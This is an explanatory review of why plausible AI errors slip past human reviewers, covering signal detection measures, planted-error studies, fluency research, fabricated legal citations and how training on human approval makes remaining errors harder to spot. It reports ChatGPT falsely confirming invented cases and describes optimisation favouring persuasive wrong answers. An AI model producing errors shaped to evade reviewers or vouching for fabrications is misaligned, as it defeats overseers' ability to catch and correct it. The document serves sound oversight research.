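# Why plausible machine errors evade human review, and what that means for oversight

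## Human review of AI output and how its success is measured

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it, and can correct or reject it. Law and policy treat this as one kind of human oversight, which the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and its output and intervening when there seems to be a risk. They judge its effectiveness by the harm it prevents. People can prevent harm by taking over when the system fails, by detecting its errors, or by combining their judgement with the machine's to do better than either could alone. Review is mostly error detection, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that reliable error detection is crucial to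 oversight in general.

### What reviewers do

A rater helping to train a language model reads several answers to the same question and marks the best one. A doctor reads the note an AI scribe drafted after listening to a consultation, then corrects and signs it. A programmer reads a change written by a coding assistant and decides whether to add it to the shared code. A person running an agent, an AI system that acts on a computer by itself, sees a proposed command and clicks to approve or refuse it.

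The rater's verdicts are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. For a long time, people normally ran Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, with approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default where the agent asked before it ran any command or changed any file.

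These people have very different information to go on. The doctor was in the room and the programmer can run tests, while the rater may have only the text and some general knowledge. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and the right intentions. A reject button meets only the first. A rater who cannot look anything up has the power to reject a false answer but no grounds for doing so.

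"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, examined what remains for people to do once designers have automated most of a task. Bainbridge argued that the operator keeps whatever the designers could not automate and gains the exhausting duty of monitoring the rest. The operator also stops practising the skills needed in a rare emergency, and so needs more training than before. Doctors who seldom write notes and programmers who seldom write code may be losing their skills in the same way, though this is an argument by analogy. Sterz and colleagues point to a further irony, which is that organisations often bring in AI to outperform human experts and then appoint those experts to oversee it.

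Research on automation also supplied the term automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement.

### Conspicuous errors, plausible errors and omissions

Suppose that a woman sees her doctor about her blood pressure. The doctor renews her tablets and asks her to have a blood test one week before her next visit, which will be in three months. She mentions in passing that she has lost six kilos without trying. The AI scribe drafts this note:

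> Follow-up for high blood pressure. Reading today 138/84. No known drug allergies. Allergic to penicillin. Continue lisinopril 10 mg daily. Blood test in one week. Return in three months.

The two sentences about allergies contradict each other, a conspicuous error that a stranger could spot from the page alone. "Blood test in one week" is a plausible error because it is a normal instruction in the usual place, but it is wrong by nearly three months. Only someone who remembers the conversation or goes back to the recording will catch it. The missing remark about lost weight is an omission, which leaves nothing on the page to check, so the doctor has to recall the remark and then notice that it is missing.

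Real AI scribes make such mistakes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians at the University of California, Davis, rate 356 draft notes on their own visits. One draft contained almost exactly the blood-test mistake above, and another left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations (statements nobody had made during the visit) in 11.5%, and real remarks included by accident or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they judged that an error risked serious harm if left uncorrected.

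Those percentages count only what the physicians noticed, so the true rates are probably higher, and omissions are the most likely to be undercounted. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), explains that a clinician must recognise what is absent to find an omission, whereas other errors leave something on the page to correct. In the studies it covered, the omission rate was 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript, and the hallucination rate was 1.47% of the sentences in the note. However, 44% of the hallucinations were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

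### Catches, misses and false alarms

A reviewer's decision to pass or flag an output has four possible outcomes. Flagging a flawed output is a catch, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a correct output is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct pass. The catch rate is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer flags, and the miss rate is one minus the catch rate. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags.

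Langer and colleagues propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from noise. The theory treats the reviewer's suspicion of each output as a number. Flawed outputs arouse more suspicion than correct ones on average, but the two groups overlap, since some correct sentences look odd and some false ones look fine. On a graph, suspicion forms one bell curve for correct outputs and another, further to the right, for flawed ones. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime".

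Somewhere along the axis the reviewer draws a line, the criterion, and flags everything to the right of it. The part of the flawed curve beyond the line is the catch rate. The part of the correct curve beyond the line is the false alarm rate. If the curves have the same width, a researcher can work back from the two rates to the reviewer:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

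Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The criterion c is zero for a reviewer who leans neither way, negative for one who flags readily, and positive for one who flags reluctantly. A reviewer who catches 80% of flawed outputs and raises false alarms on 10% of correct ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and a c of 0.22.

On this account, a perfectly plausible error arouses no more suspicion than a correct output does, so the two curves coincide and d′ is zero. A reviewer can still catch more errors by becoming more suspicious, but the false alarm rate rises just as fast, and flagging at random would work as well. Telling reviewers to be careful may change only the criterion, the level of suspicion at which they flag an output. To raise d′, reviewers need something that separates flawed outputs from correct ones, such as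 the source document or a test.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why both the catch rate and the false alarm rate matter, though its overseers were AI models, not people. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and the models could always see a customer review that exposed the fault. The experiment varied how thoroughly the recommending system claimed to have checked its own work. The catch rate hardly changed, from 99.3% when the system gave no such account to 100% when it gave the most detailed one. But in the most susceptible model, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. Judged only by its catch rate, that model would have looked like an excellent overseer, even though it ended up rejecting nearly everything.

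### Accuracy and residual errors

Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor measure of a reviewer when errors are uncommon. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, a base rate of 5%, someone who approves all of them without reading is 95% accurate but has a catch rate of zero. The table compares that person with a reviewer who reads the outputs and has the d′ of 2.12 from the example above, using three different criteria.

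| Reviewer | Criterion c | False alarm rate | Catch rate | Errors missed, of 50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | – | 0% | 0% | 50 | 95% |
| Flags reluctantly | 1.26 | 1% | 42% | 29 | 96% |
| Nearly neutral | 0.22 | 10% | 80% | 10 | 90% |
| Flags readily | −0.54 | 30% | 95% | 3 | 71% |

When errors are rare, a person who approves everything unread can score higher on accuracy than a reviewer who catches four errors in five but also raises false alarms. The best criterion depends on the base rate of errors and on how serious a miss and a false alarm are. Accuracy gives both mistakes the same weight, although they are seldom equally serious in a hospital or a law firm.

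People who rely on reviewed output care most about the errors still in it. These residual errors, as a share of everything reviewed, equal the base rate times the miss rate. For example, the Davis physicians created 7,545 clinical notes with the scribe during the pilot. If 5.3% of the drafts contained a potentially serious error, as in the rated sample, there were about 400 such drafts. The study did not measure a catch rate, but if physicians caught 80% of these errors, they would have signed about 80 notes with the error still there, or 1.1% of the total.

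Halving a model's error rate halves the errors left after review only if reviewers keep checking as hard as before. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) treats checking as a search. If an error takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of still not having found it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ). When κ is five minutes, five minutes of checking miss 37% of errors and ten minutes miss 14%. Lijo then asks how long a sensible worker would check, given the time an escaped error takes to deal with. In one example, an error takes ten minutes to repair if the worker finds it and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. The worker's best policy leaves residual errors at about 0.85%, whatever the model's error rate, until that rate falls below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile. Up to that point, a better model reduces the time spent checking but not the errors in the finished work.

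The residual rate is constant under the assumed search curve but drifts under others. Lijo's experiment also used an AI reviewer, which checked figures in short financial briefs. When told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, where it had previously let through none. The experiment does not show whether people respond as sharply, but the base rate and the miss rate can clearly move in opposite directions.

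Organisations can easily measure how often reviewers leave AI output unedited or approve it, but neither rate measures the share of errors they catch. Of the 960 notes for which Taylor and colleagues had editing data, physicians left 14.9% entirely unedited. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Both figures may be cause for alarm, but a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of these drafts and commands, because most of the drafts had nothing wrong with them and most commands are harmless.

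### The planted-error experiment

To calculate a catch rate, a researcher must know which outputs are flawed, which is difficult with natural errors because they are scarce and often debatable. The audit in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* covered 50 AI drafts and found one invented statement, about a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, all but the least experienced removed the statement. One error and six readers are too few to support a general catch rate. The auditors also found six omissions, but when the same physicians wrote up those cases by hand, 21 of their 36 notes left out the item missing from the AI draft, which makes it doubtful that the omissions were errors.

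Most of the evidence on review therefore comes from planted errors. The researcher takes outputs believed to be correct, alters some of them in a known way, gives the whole set to reviewers without revealing where the changes are, and counts how many they flag. Flags on unaltered outputs supply the false alarm rate. (The same device can train reviewers as well as measure them.)

Anthropic ran a large experiment of this kind in which 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. For anyone who read it, the command was closer to a conspicuous error than a plausible one, so plausibility can hardly explain most of the misses. However, the testers were not protecting their own code, and people with something to lose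 might do better. Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace manual approval with an automated check. It did not report the testers' false alarm rate, which is needed to calculate their d′.

The main weakness of the method is that planted mistakes may differ from natural ones, and can be too easy to catch. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, had a language model insert 1,164 contradictions into machine-learning papers to test AI reviewers, and asked people to judge how naturally 50 of them read. The raters found that 34% of these did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences. A reviewer could notice the poor fit without understanding the mistake, which would inflate the catch rate.

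A comparison of planted and natural errors in AI-written code supports the same conclusion, with limitations. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) followed 917 students on a beginners' programming course. Students received the assistant's code unchanged if it failed its tests; if it passed, the system first planted a small bug in it. On their first attempt, students resolved 90% of the planted bugs and 51% of the natural ones. Those who edited the code changed a median of 4 characters for a planted bug and 24 for a natural one. The researchers do not conclude that planted bugs are inherently easier, because the system planted them only where the assistant had already solved the problem. The students also saw which tests had failed, so the experiment measured how well they repaired known bugs, not whether they would have noticed them.

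The catch rate for planted errors depends partly on how hard experimenters make them to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for AI systems to find. The systems caught nearly everything in the first set, so Litvak made a subtler one, partly by deleting key passages. The best system then caught 71 of the 100. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded its planted errors from subtle to blatant, and almost every AI system caught a larger share of the errors as they became more blatant.

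A catch rate from planted errors therefore measures how well a reviewer did on a particular set of mistakes. It is more reliable for comparing two ways of reviewing the same set than for predicting how many natural errors will get through. Litvak spread the errors evenly over many categories and concedes that nobody knows how errors in real papers are distributed. If the kinds that reviewers miss are also the most common, the catch rate for natural errors is lower than the measured one.

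## How fluency and plausibility hide errors

A doctor may sign the note with the mistaken "Blood test in one week" because the note reads smoothly and nothing else on the page contradicts the instruction, so nothing prompts the doctor to stop and check. The doctor also did say "one week", and a quick reader can mistake the wrong instruction for the right one.

Careful reading may catch an error hidden by smooth wording or a near match, but it can't help a reader who lacks the fact that would expose it.

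### What polish does to a reviewer

When people write, bad prose and careless thinking often go together, so a reviewer can reasonably treat a garbled sentence as a warning. Language models weaken that connection because their false statements are as well written as their true ones. Yesil Science's *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (2026) describes a study in which physicians rated medical abstracts by GPT-5, half of them deliberately false. The true abstracts scored 3.40 for grammar and 3.23 for structure, and the false ones scored 3.43 and 3.20.

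In signal detection theory, polish could do harm in two ways. It could make a reviewer less suspicious of every output, which has the same effect as a higher criterion, or it could remove a sign that used to distinguish flawed outputs, which lowers sensitivity. The table starts from the earlier example of a reviewer with a d′ of 2.12, with polish assumed to lower suspicion by half a standard deviation.

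| Effect of polish | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Lowers suspicion of every output | 63% | 4% | 2.12 | 0.72 |
| Lowers suspicion of flawed outputs only | 63% | 10% | 1.62 | 0.47 |

The catch rate falls to 63% either way, so readers cannot distinguish the two effects if a study reports only the catch rate. The difference matters because telling reviewers to be stricter can fully undo a general loss of suspicion but cannot replace a lost sign of error.

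Reviewers who miss plausible errors might have missed clumsy ones too, so a low catch rate for plausible errors does not show that plausibility is the cause. To test that, an experimenter has to vary the plausibility and keep everything else the same. Psychologists have done this many times with trivia questions and short sentences, but researchers have seldom done it with AI output.

### Ease of reading and belief

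Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in information. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were slightly more likely to judge the easy-to-read statements true.

Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and its effect is more dependable. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977), students rated the truth of plausible statements on a seven-point scale in three sessions. The average rating for statements repeated in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while the average for new statements did not rise. *The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies of this illusory truth effect and estimated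 its size at 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) also found the effect in a stricter test, whose design a journal had accepted before the data came in. Its 567 participants gave repeated statements an average rating of 4.52 and new ones 4.14.

Knowing the right answer does not fully protect people from believing a false statement. *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) found that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted facts the participants knew. But repetition raises belief in true statements as well as false ones, so it seems to lower people's criterion for accepting a statement more than it reduces their ability to tell true from false.

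Making text harder to read has not reliably made people think harder. *Overcoming Intuition* (Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2007) gave 40 students three questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Students who read them in a faint, small font answered 2.45 correctly on average, against 1.90 for those who read them in a clear font. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on the number of correct answers. Printing AI drafts in a hard-to-read font would probably slow reviewers down and have little other effect.

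The effect of repetition is well supported, unlike the idea that difficulty triggers careful thought. Neither quite matches the task of reviewing AI output, where the reviewer is usually reading a well-written sentence for the first time. Applying the findings on repeated trivia to polished drafts therefore requires an inference, though a reasonable one.

People can also learn to treat fluency as a sign that a statement is false. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) trained participants on statements where the easily processed ones were mostly false, and they became less inclined to believe statements that were easy to process. On this view, readers trust smooth text because the smooth text they have read has tended to be true. Reviewers who learned that smoothness doesn't indicate accuracy in AI output might stop relying on it, but they would still need another way to find the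 errors.

### Well-written AI answers

The 20 emergency doctors and trauma surgeons who read the GPT-5 abstracts were poor at telling true from false and clearly leaned towards acceptance. They worked at four German hospitals, and each read four abstracts. They said they would act on 31 of the 40 true abstracts they saw and 23 of the 40 false ones. If refusing to act counts as a flag, their catch rate was 42.5% and their false alarm rate was 22.5%, which gives a d′ of about 0.57 and a c of about 0.47.

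With 80 ratings, even that small d′ is uncertain. Yesil Science gives a likelihood ratio of 1.35, so a physician was 1.35 times as likely to act on a true abstract as on a false one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.98 to 1.85, which includes 1, the ratio expected if physicians could not tell them apart. Refusing to act is also an imperfect sign of disbelief, since a physician can believe a finding and still have good reasons not to change a treatment.

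The physicians rated the abstracts they would act on higher for accuracy, precision and structure, but not for grammar. This correlation doesn't establish that persuasiveness drove their intentions, as Yesil Science concludes. The same person gave both answers, so a physician who already liked an abstract may have rated it generously on every measure. The results also don't rule out an effect of grammar, because the true and false abstracts were about equally well written and nobody saw a clumsy version. The study found low sensitivity in polished text but didn't test whether the polish caused it.

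*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes an experiment with an even lower catch rate. Junior clinicians looked for hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o during simulated encounters. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, which suggests that a lack of motivation was not the main problem. But without a false alarm rate, we can't tell whether the clinicians were unable to see the errors or unwilling to challenge them.

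Such figures can't be put down to AI prose alone, since expert readers missed most planted flaws long before language models existed. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) planted eight weaknesses in a human-written paper and sent it to reviewers for a medical journal, who commented on two of the eight on average.

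Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, studied more directly how people judge well-formed answers. Evaluators scored anonymous models over three rounds on qualities including reasoning, coherence and citation reliability. They often confused separate qualities, for example treating a relevant answer as correct. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers. But the researchers changed the scoring method along with the tasks in each round, so the denser material may not have been the cause.

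### Wrong words that fit

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", most people answer "two", although they know that the man in the story was Noah. *From Words to Meaning* (Erickson and Mattson, 1981) introduced this Moses illusion. Participants were told to say so if a question had something wrong with it, and they read each question aloud, so they could not have skipped the name. Even so, 81% answered "two".

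The illusion depends on how closely the substitute resembles the right name. Readers reject Nixon as the builder of the ark but often accept Moses, who, like Noah, is an Old Testament patriarch with a story about water. *Moses Beats Adam* (van Oostendorp and de Mul, 1990) found that people missed the switch more often when the wrong name was closer in meaning to the right one. *Locus of the Moses Illusion* (Reder and Kusbit, 1991) tested several explanations, including the possibility that people notice the mistake and politely ignore it. It favoured the idea that readers compare a sentence with memory only roughly and accept anything close enough. This is a sensible way to read, since people seldom choose exactly the right words.

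Readers can also miss a wrong word because it fits the context. *A Case Study of Anomaly Detection* (Barton and Sanford, 1993) described an accident and asked readers where the survivors should be buried. They noticed the error much less often when the accident was a plane crash, which brings burials to mind, than when it was a bicycle crash. Only the word's fit with the context changed, so the result is strong evidence that plausibility itself hides errors.

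A proofreader can spot a misspelling such as "trcak" for "track" on its own, but needs the rest of the sentence to see that "trial" should be "trail". *Task Effects Reveal Cognitive Flexibility Responding to Frequency and Predictability* (Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues, 2014) tracked people's eyes as they checked for one kind of error or the other. How well a word suited its sentence affected reading times more than in ordinary reading when the errors were real words, but not when they were non-words. To catch a wrong word, proofreaders had to work out what the sentence meant and check each word against it, which they could skip when looking for misspellings. Language models rarely misspell anything, so nearly all their errors require the harder kind of checking.

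*Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008) connected this illusion with fluency. When the Moses question was printed in a clear font, 88% of people answered "two", compared with 53% when the font was hard to read. However, the hard font also lowered the share of right answers to a question with nothing wrong in it. People seem to have become warier of whatever answer came to mind first, right or wrong. This pattern fits a change in criterion, with little sign of better sensitivity. The size of the drop from 88% to 53% is also somewhat doubtful, given what happened to the font effect on trick questions.

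A trial of AI-written discharge documents may show a clinical version of the Moses illusion. Yesil Science's *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to have staff either assemble their discharge document from templates or start from a draft by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts, and doctors edited 48 of those drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support (82%), but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (27%).

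Both kinds of error arose naturally in fluent text, and the same group of doctors saw both. General inattention or reluctance to edit would have affected both kinds, so neither explains the gap. The Moses illusion suggests an explanation. A doctor who knows what an abbreviation stands for may read that meaning into a wrong expansion, because the expansion appears in the right place and is on roughly the right topic. An unsupported addition has no correct counterpart in the doctor's memory, so it stands out as new.

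The trial did not test this explanation, and doctors may instead have noticed some of the wrong expansions and left them because the errors did no harm. The researchers judged that none of the 117 final records for physicians contained a seriously consequential discrepancy. The account also does not report how often doctors changed correct expansions, so their d′ for abbreviations is unknown. The percentages are rough because there were 22 errors of each kind, some probably from the same drafts.

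Some wrong expansions are dangerous. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of AI advice in African primary care, found hallucinated content in 50 of 1,469 responses. In 14 of those, the model had misidentified a drug or misread an acronym. One response took "FGC", the clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", to mean "female genital circumcision". A reader would probably catch that error because it is unrelated to the rest of the note. An expansion that fit the topic would be more dangerous because it would be harder to notice.

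### Long and confident explanations

Language models usually explain their answers, and the explanations affect how much people believe the answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Their estimates also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence, measured as the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer.

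The researchers then rewrote the explanations, varying their length and how much certainty they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. This was a change in criterion, because the added words lowered suspicion without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Wording that matched the model's internal confidence raised sensitivity, because it carried information about where the errors were. When the explanations expressed uncertainty about answers that were likely to be wrong, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

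This experiment is stronger evidence about plausibility than any of the medical studies because it varied the persuasiveness of the text and kept the questions the same. However, its participants were answering general knowledge and exam questions for a study and had no documents to check, so they had to rely mostly on the wording.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with its answers less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

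Models have not hedged reliably on their own. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked models to state their confidence and found that, on average, 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Those models are now old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such questions. The researchers also found that the people whose ratings help train models disliked text expressing uncertainty, which is one way RLHF can favour persuasive errors.

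Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. The trial varied whether the explanations were correct but not how plausible they sounded, so it does not show whether less plausible misleading explanations would have misled fewer students.

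### Readable code

Tidy prose hides false statements, but controlled evidence suggests that some kinds of tidiness make bugs in code easier to find. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, 2017), 72 professional programmers searched for defects in short pieces of code. The researchers varied only the names, using full words, abbreviations or single letters. The programmers worked 19% faster with full words. With clear names, a reader can see what the code is supposed to do and notice where it does something else.

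The benefit of descriptive variable names disappears when the names are wrong. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson (2017) asked nine professional developers to explain six functions from real software, with variables shown under either their original names or single letters. The original names gave no significant advantage in three of the functions, and some of them misled developers into mistakes. A variable called "total" that holds an average can mislead a reader much as "Moses" does in the question about the ark. The study is small, but it fits the larger body of work on wrong words in prose.

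Security flaws are even harder to spot, because code with a security flaw usually does everything the programmer asked for. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review code that accepted outside input without checking it properly. Reviewers found the flaw more often when the code made a possible attack visible. When the researchers told those who had missed it that the code contained a vulnerability, many found it, but 60 still could not.

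That second stage separates two groups that a plain catch rate would combine. The reviewers who found the flaw after the warning knew enough to recognise it but had not been suspicious enough to look for it. The 60 who still missed it needed more than suspicion. No one tells reviewers in ordinary work that a flaw is certainly present, so the improvement is probably the most that vigilance could achieve.

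None of these experiments used AI-written code, but *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports one that did. In it, 47 people completed programming tasks, some with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. The assistant used a model from 2022, so the security of its code is weak evidence about current tools. Users of newer tools may still be overconfident, but this study could not show what caused the overconfidence because the researchers did not vary how the code looked.

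### Mistakes that only an outside source exposes

In 2023 a lawyer suing the airline Avianca on behalf of a passenger used ChatGPT for legal research and filed a brief that cited decisions no court had made. One was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)". The citation is in the correct form and gives two believable parties, a real series of law reports, a real appeals court and a recent year. Nobody could tell from the brief alone that the case did not exist.

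The airline's lawyers discovered that the case was invented when they tried to look it up. The lawyer who used ChatGPT had tried to check the case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and it answered that it was. When the court demanded copies of the decisions, the passenger's lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge described the legal analysis in the Varghese text as gibberish. The invented case was plausible as one line in a brief, but the full opinion made the error conspicuous. The court fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

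A reader who has only the brief can barely tell a well-made false citation from a real one (d′ is close to zero), but with a legal database d′ is very high and the check takes a minute or two. Lawyers have such databases, so the cases that reach the courts mostly involve people who didn't check. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, which had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025. It includes only fabrications that somebody caught, so it can't be used to calculate a catch rate without knowing how many went unnoticed.

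The problem has spread well beyond the law. *AI Hallucinations and Fake Citations Threaten Trust in Biomedical Research* (Baranwal, 2026) describes two large studies of references to works that do not exist. In one, published in *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues audited 2.5 million biomedical papers. A false reference in a published paper has got past the authors, and usually peer reviewers and an editor too, any of whom could have searched for the title.

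A real case may not support the sentence that cites it, and this is harder to check than whether the case exists. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial legal research tools that draw on databases of real cases, and counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if the source it cited did not support it. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. The rate has probably fallen since those 2024 products, but unsupported citations remain instructive because a lawyer who looked up the case name would find it and might check no further.

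Ashoo divides the checking of an AI's medical answer into similar stages. A physician can quickly confirm that a reference exists and contains the claim. It takes much longer to judge whether the model has interpreted the study properly, including its limitations and the patients it excluded. The hardest stage is deciding whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence together and suits the particular patient, and by then the physician has done most of the work that the AI was supposed to save. The recommendation may be wrong even if every citation is real and every sentence is defensible.

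Sometimes the outside fact needed to catch an error is simple. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of three commercial AI scribes included physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. A physical examination is a normal part of a medical note, so a later reader would have no reason to question it, but the doctor who made the call would know that none took place. In the African primary care study, the AI system treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal for a patient in Nairobi. The advice would look reasonable to anyone who forgot that the city is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where blood oxygen levels are lower.

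Doctors can also accept an invented diagnosis. Researchers at Lille University Hospital and elsewhere tested how doctors respond when a language model suggests a disease that does not exist, and 44% of the residents believed it was real, according to Yamashita's report for ITmedia NEWS (2026). Because there are thousands of rare diseases and no doctor knows them all, a resident who did not recognise the name could easily have taken it for a gap in their own knowledge.

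### Expertise and access to sources

Knowledge does help people catch errors. In *Expertise Effects in the Moses Illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) gave graduate students in biology and history questions with false assumptions, such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold.) The students were looking for errors, and they caught more in their own subject than in the other. But they still missed some in their own subject, even when the researchers had printed the errors in bold and underlined them. The students must have seen the underlined words, so they had failed to compare them with what they knew.

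Experts also seem to use explanations differently from laypeople. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which physicians used an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt it as their own. The physicians' advantage was weaker when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view.

Knowing the case may matter as much as knowing the subject. The paediatric emergency doctors removed most of the unsupported additions in their drafts, and most of the physicians given the draft with the invented splint and dressing did the same. The errors were fluent and the documents realistic, but the reviewers caught them because they could compare the draft with a record of what had happened. The junior clinicians who found 15.8% of hallucinations had far less to compare with. The studies differ in too many other ways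 for this contrast to prove anything, but it is what we would expect if having a source raises reviewers' sensitivity to errors.

Reviewers may not use the sources available to them. Ashoo mentions a randomised trial in which AI errors misled physicians with access to standard medical resources as much as those without. Unless reviewers routinely check every claim, they look up only what they suspect is wrong, and a fluent, plausible error gives them little cause for suspicion.

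Fox and colleagues note that physicians in a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues (2025) caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors, even though omissions should be the hardest to spot because a missing fact gives the reader no text to question. AI checkers, by contrast, do much worse on omissions. Physicians may catch them because they have a firm idea of what a medical document should contain and notice when an expected item is missing. That would not help with an unexpected item, such as a remark about lost weight in a visit about blood pressure.

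## How training on human approval changes the errors that remain

The share of errors a reviewer catches depends heavily on how plausible the errors are, and two processes can make the errors that reach a reviewer more plausible. One is selection, in which better models, tests and filters remove mostly the conspicuous errors first because those are the easiest to detect. The other is optimisation, in which training rewards a model for answers that people approve of, so its wrong answers come to look right.

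### Two routes to a lower catch rate

Suppose that 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors, of which 80 are conspicuous and 20 are plausible. Reviewers catch 90% of the conspicuous errors and 30% of the plausible ones, so they miss 22. Selection might then leave only 8 conspicuous errors and 18 plausible ones. Optimisation might instead leave all 100 errors but turn 40 of the conspicuous ones into plausible ones. In this invented example, reviewers' catch rate for each kind of error does not change.

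| | Conspicuous errors | Plausible errors | Caught | Missed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 78 | 22 | 78% |
| After selection | 8 | 18 | 12.6 | 13.4 | 48% |
| After optimisation | 40 | 60 | 54 | 46 | 54% |

The catch rate falls to about half either way, so an organisation that tracked nothing else could not tell which process was at work. Selection makes review less useful while outcomes improve. Reviewers used to read about 13 outputs for every error they caught and now read about 79, but only 13 errors get past them instead of 22. (Rarity may lower the catch rate further, which the example ignores.)

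After optimisation, 46 errors get through, up from 22. Training might make up for this by also reducing the total number of errors. But reviewers miss 46% of the new mixture, so the model would have to make fewer than 48 errors, instead of 100, for fewer than 22 to get through.

### How missed errors become rewarded errors

RLHF usually trains a separate reward model to predict how human raters would compare or score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve answers with invented citations, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and it then scores thousands of answers that no person reads.

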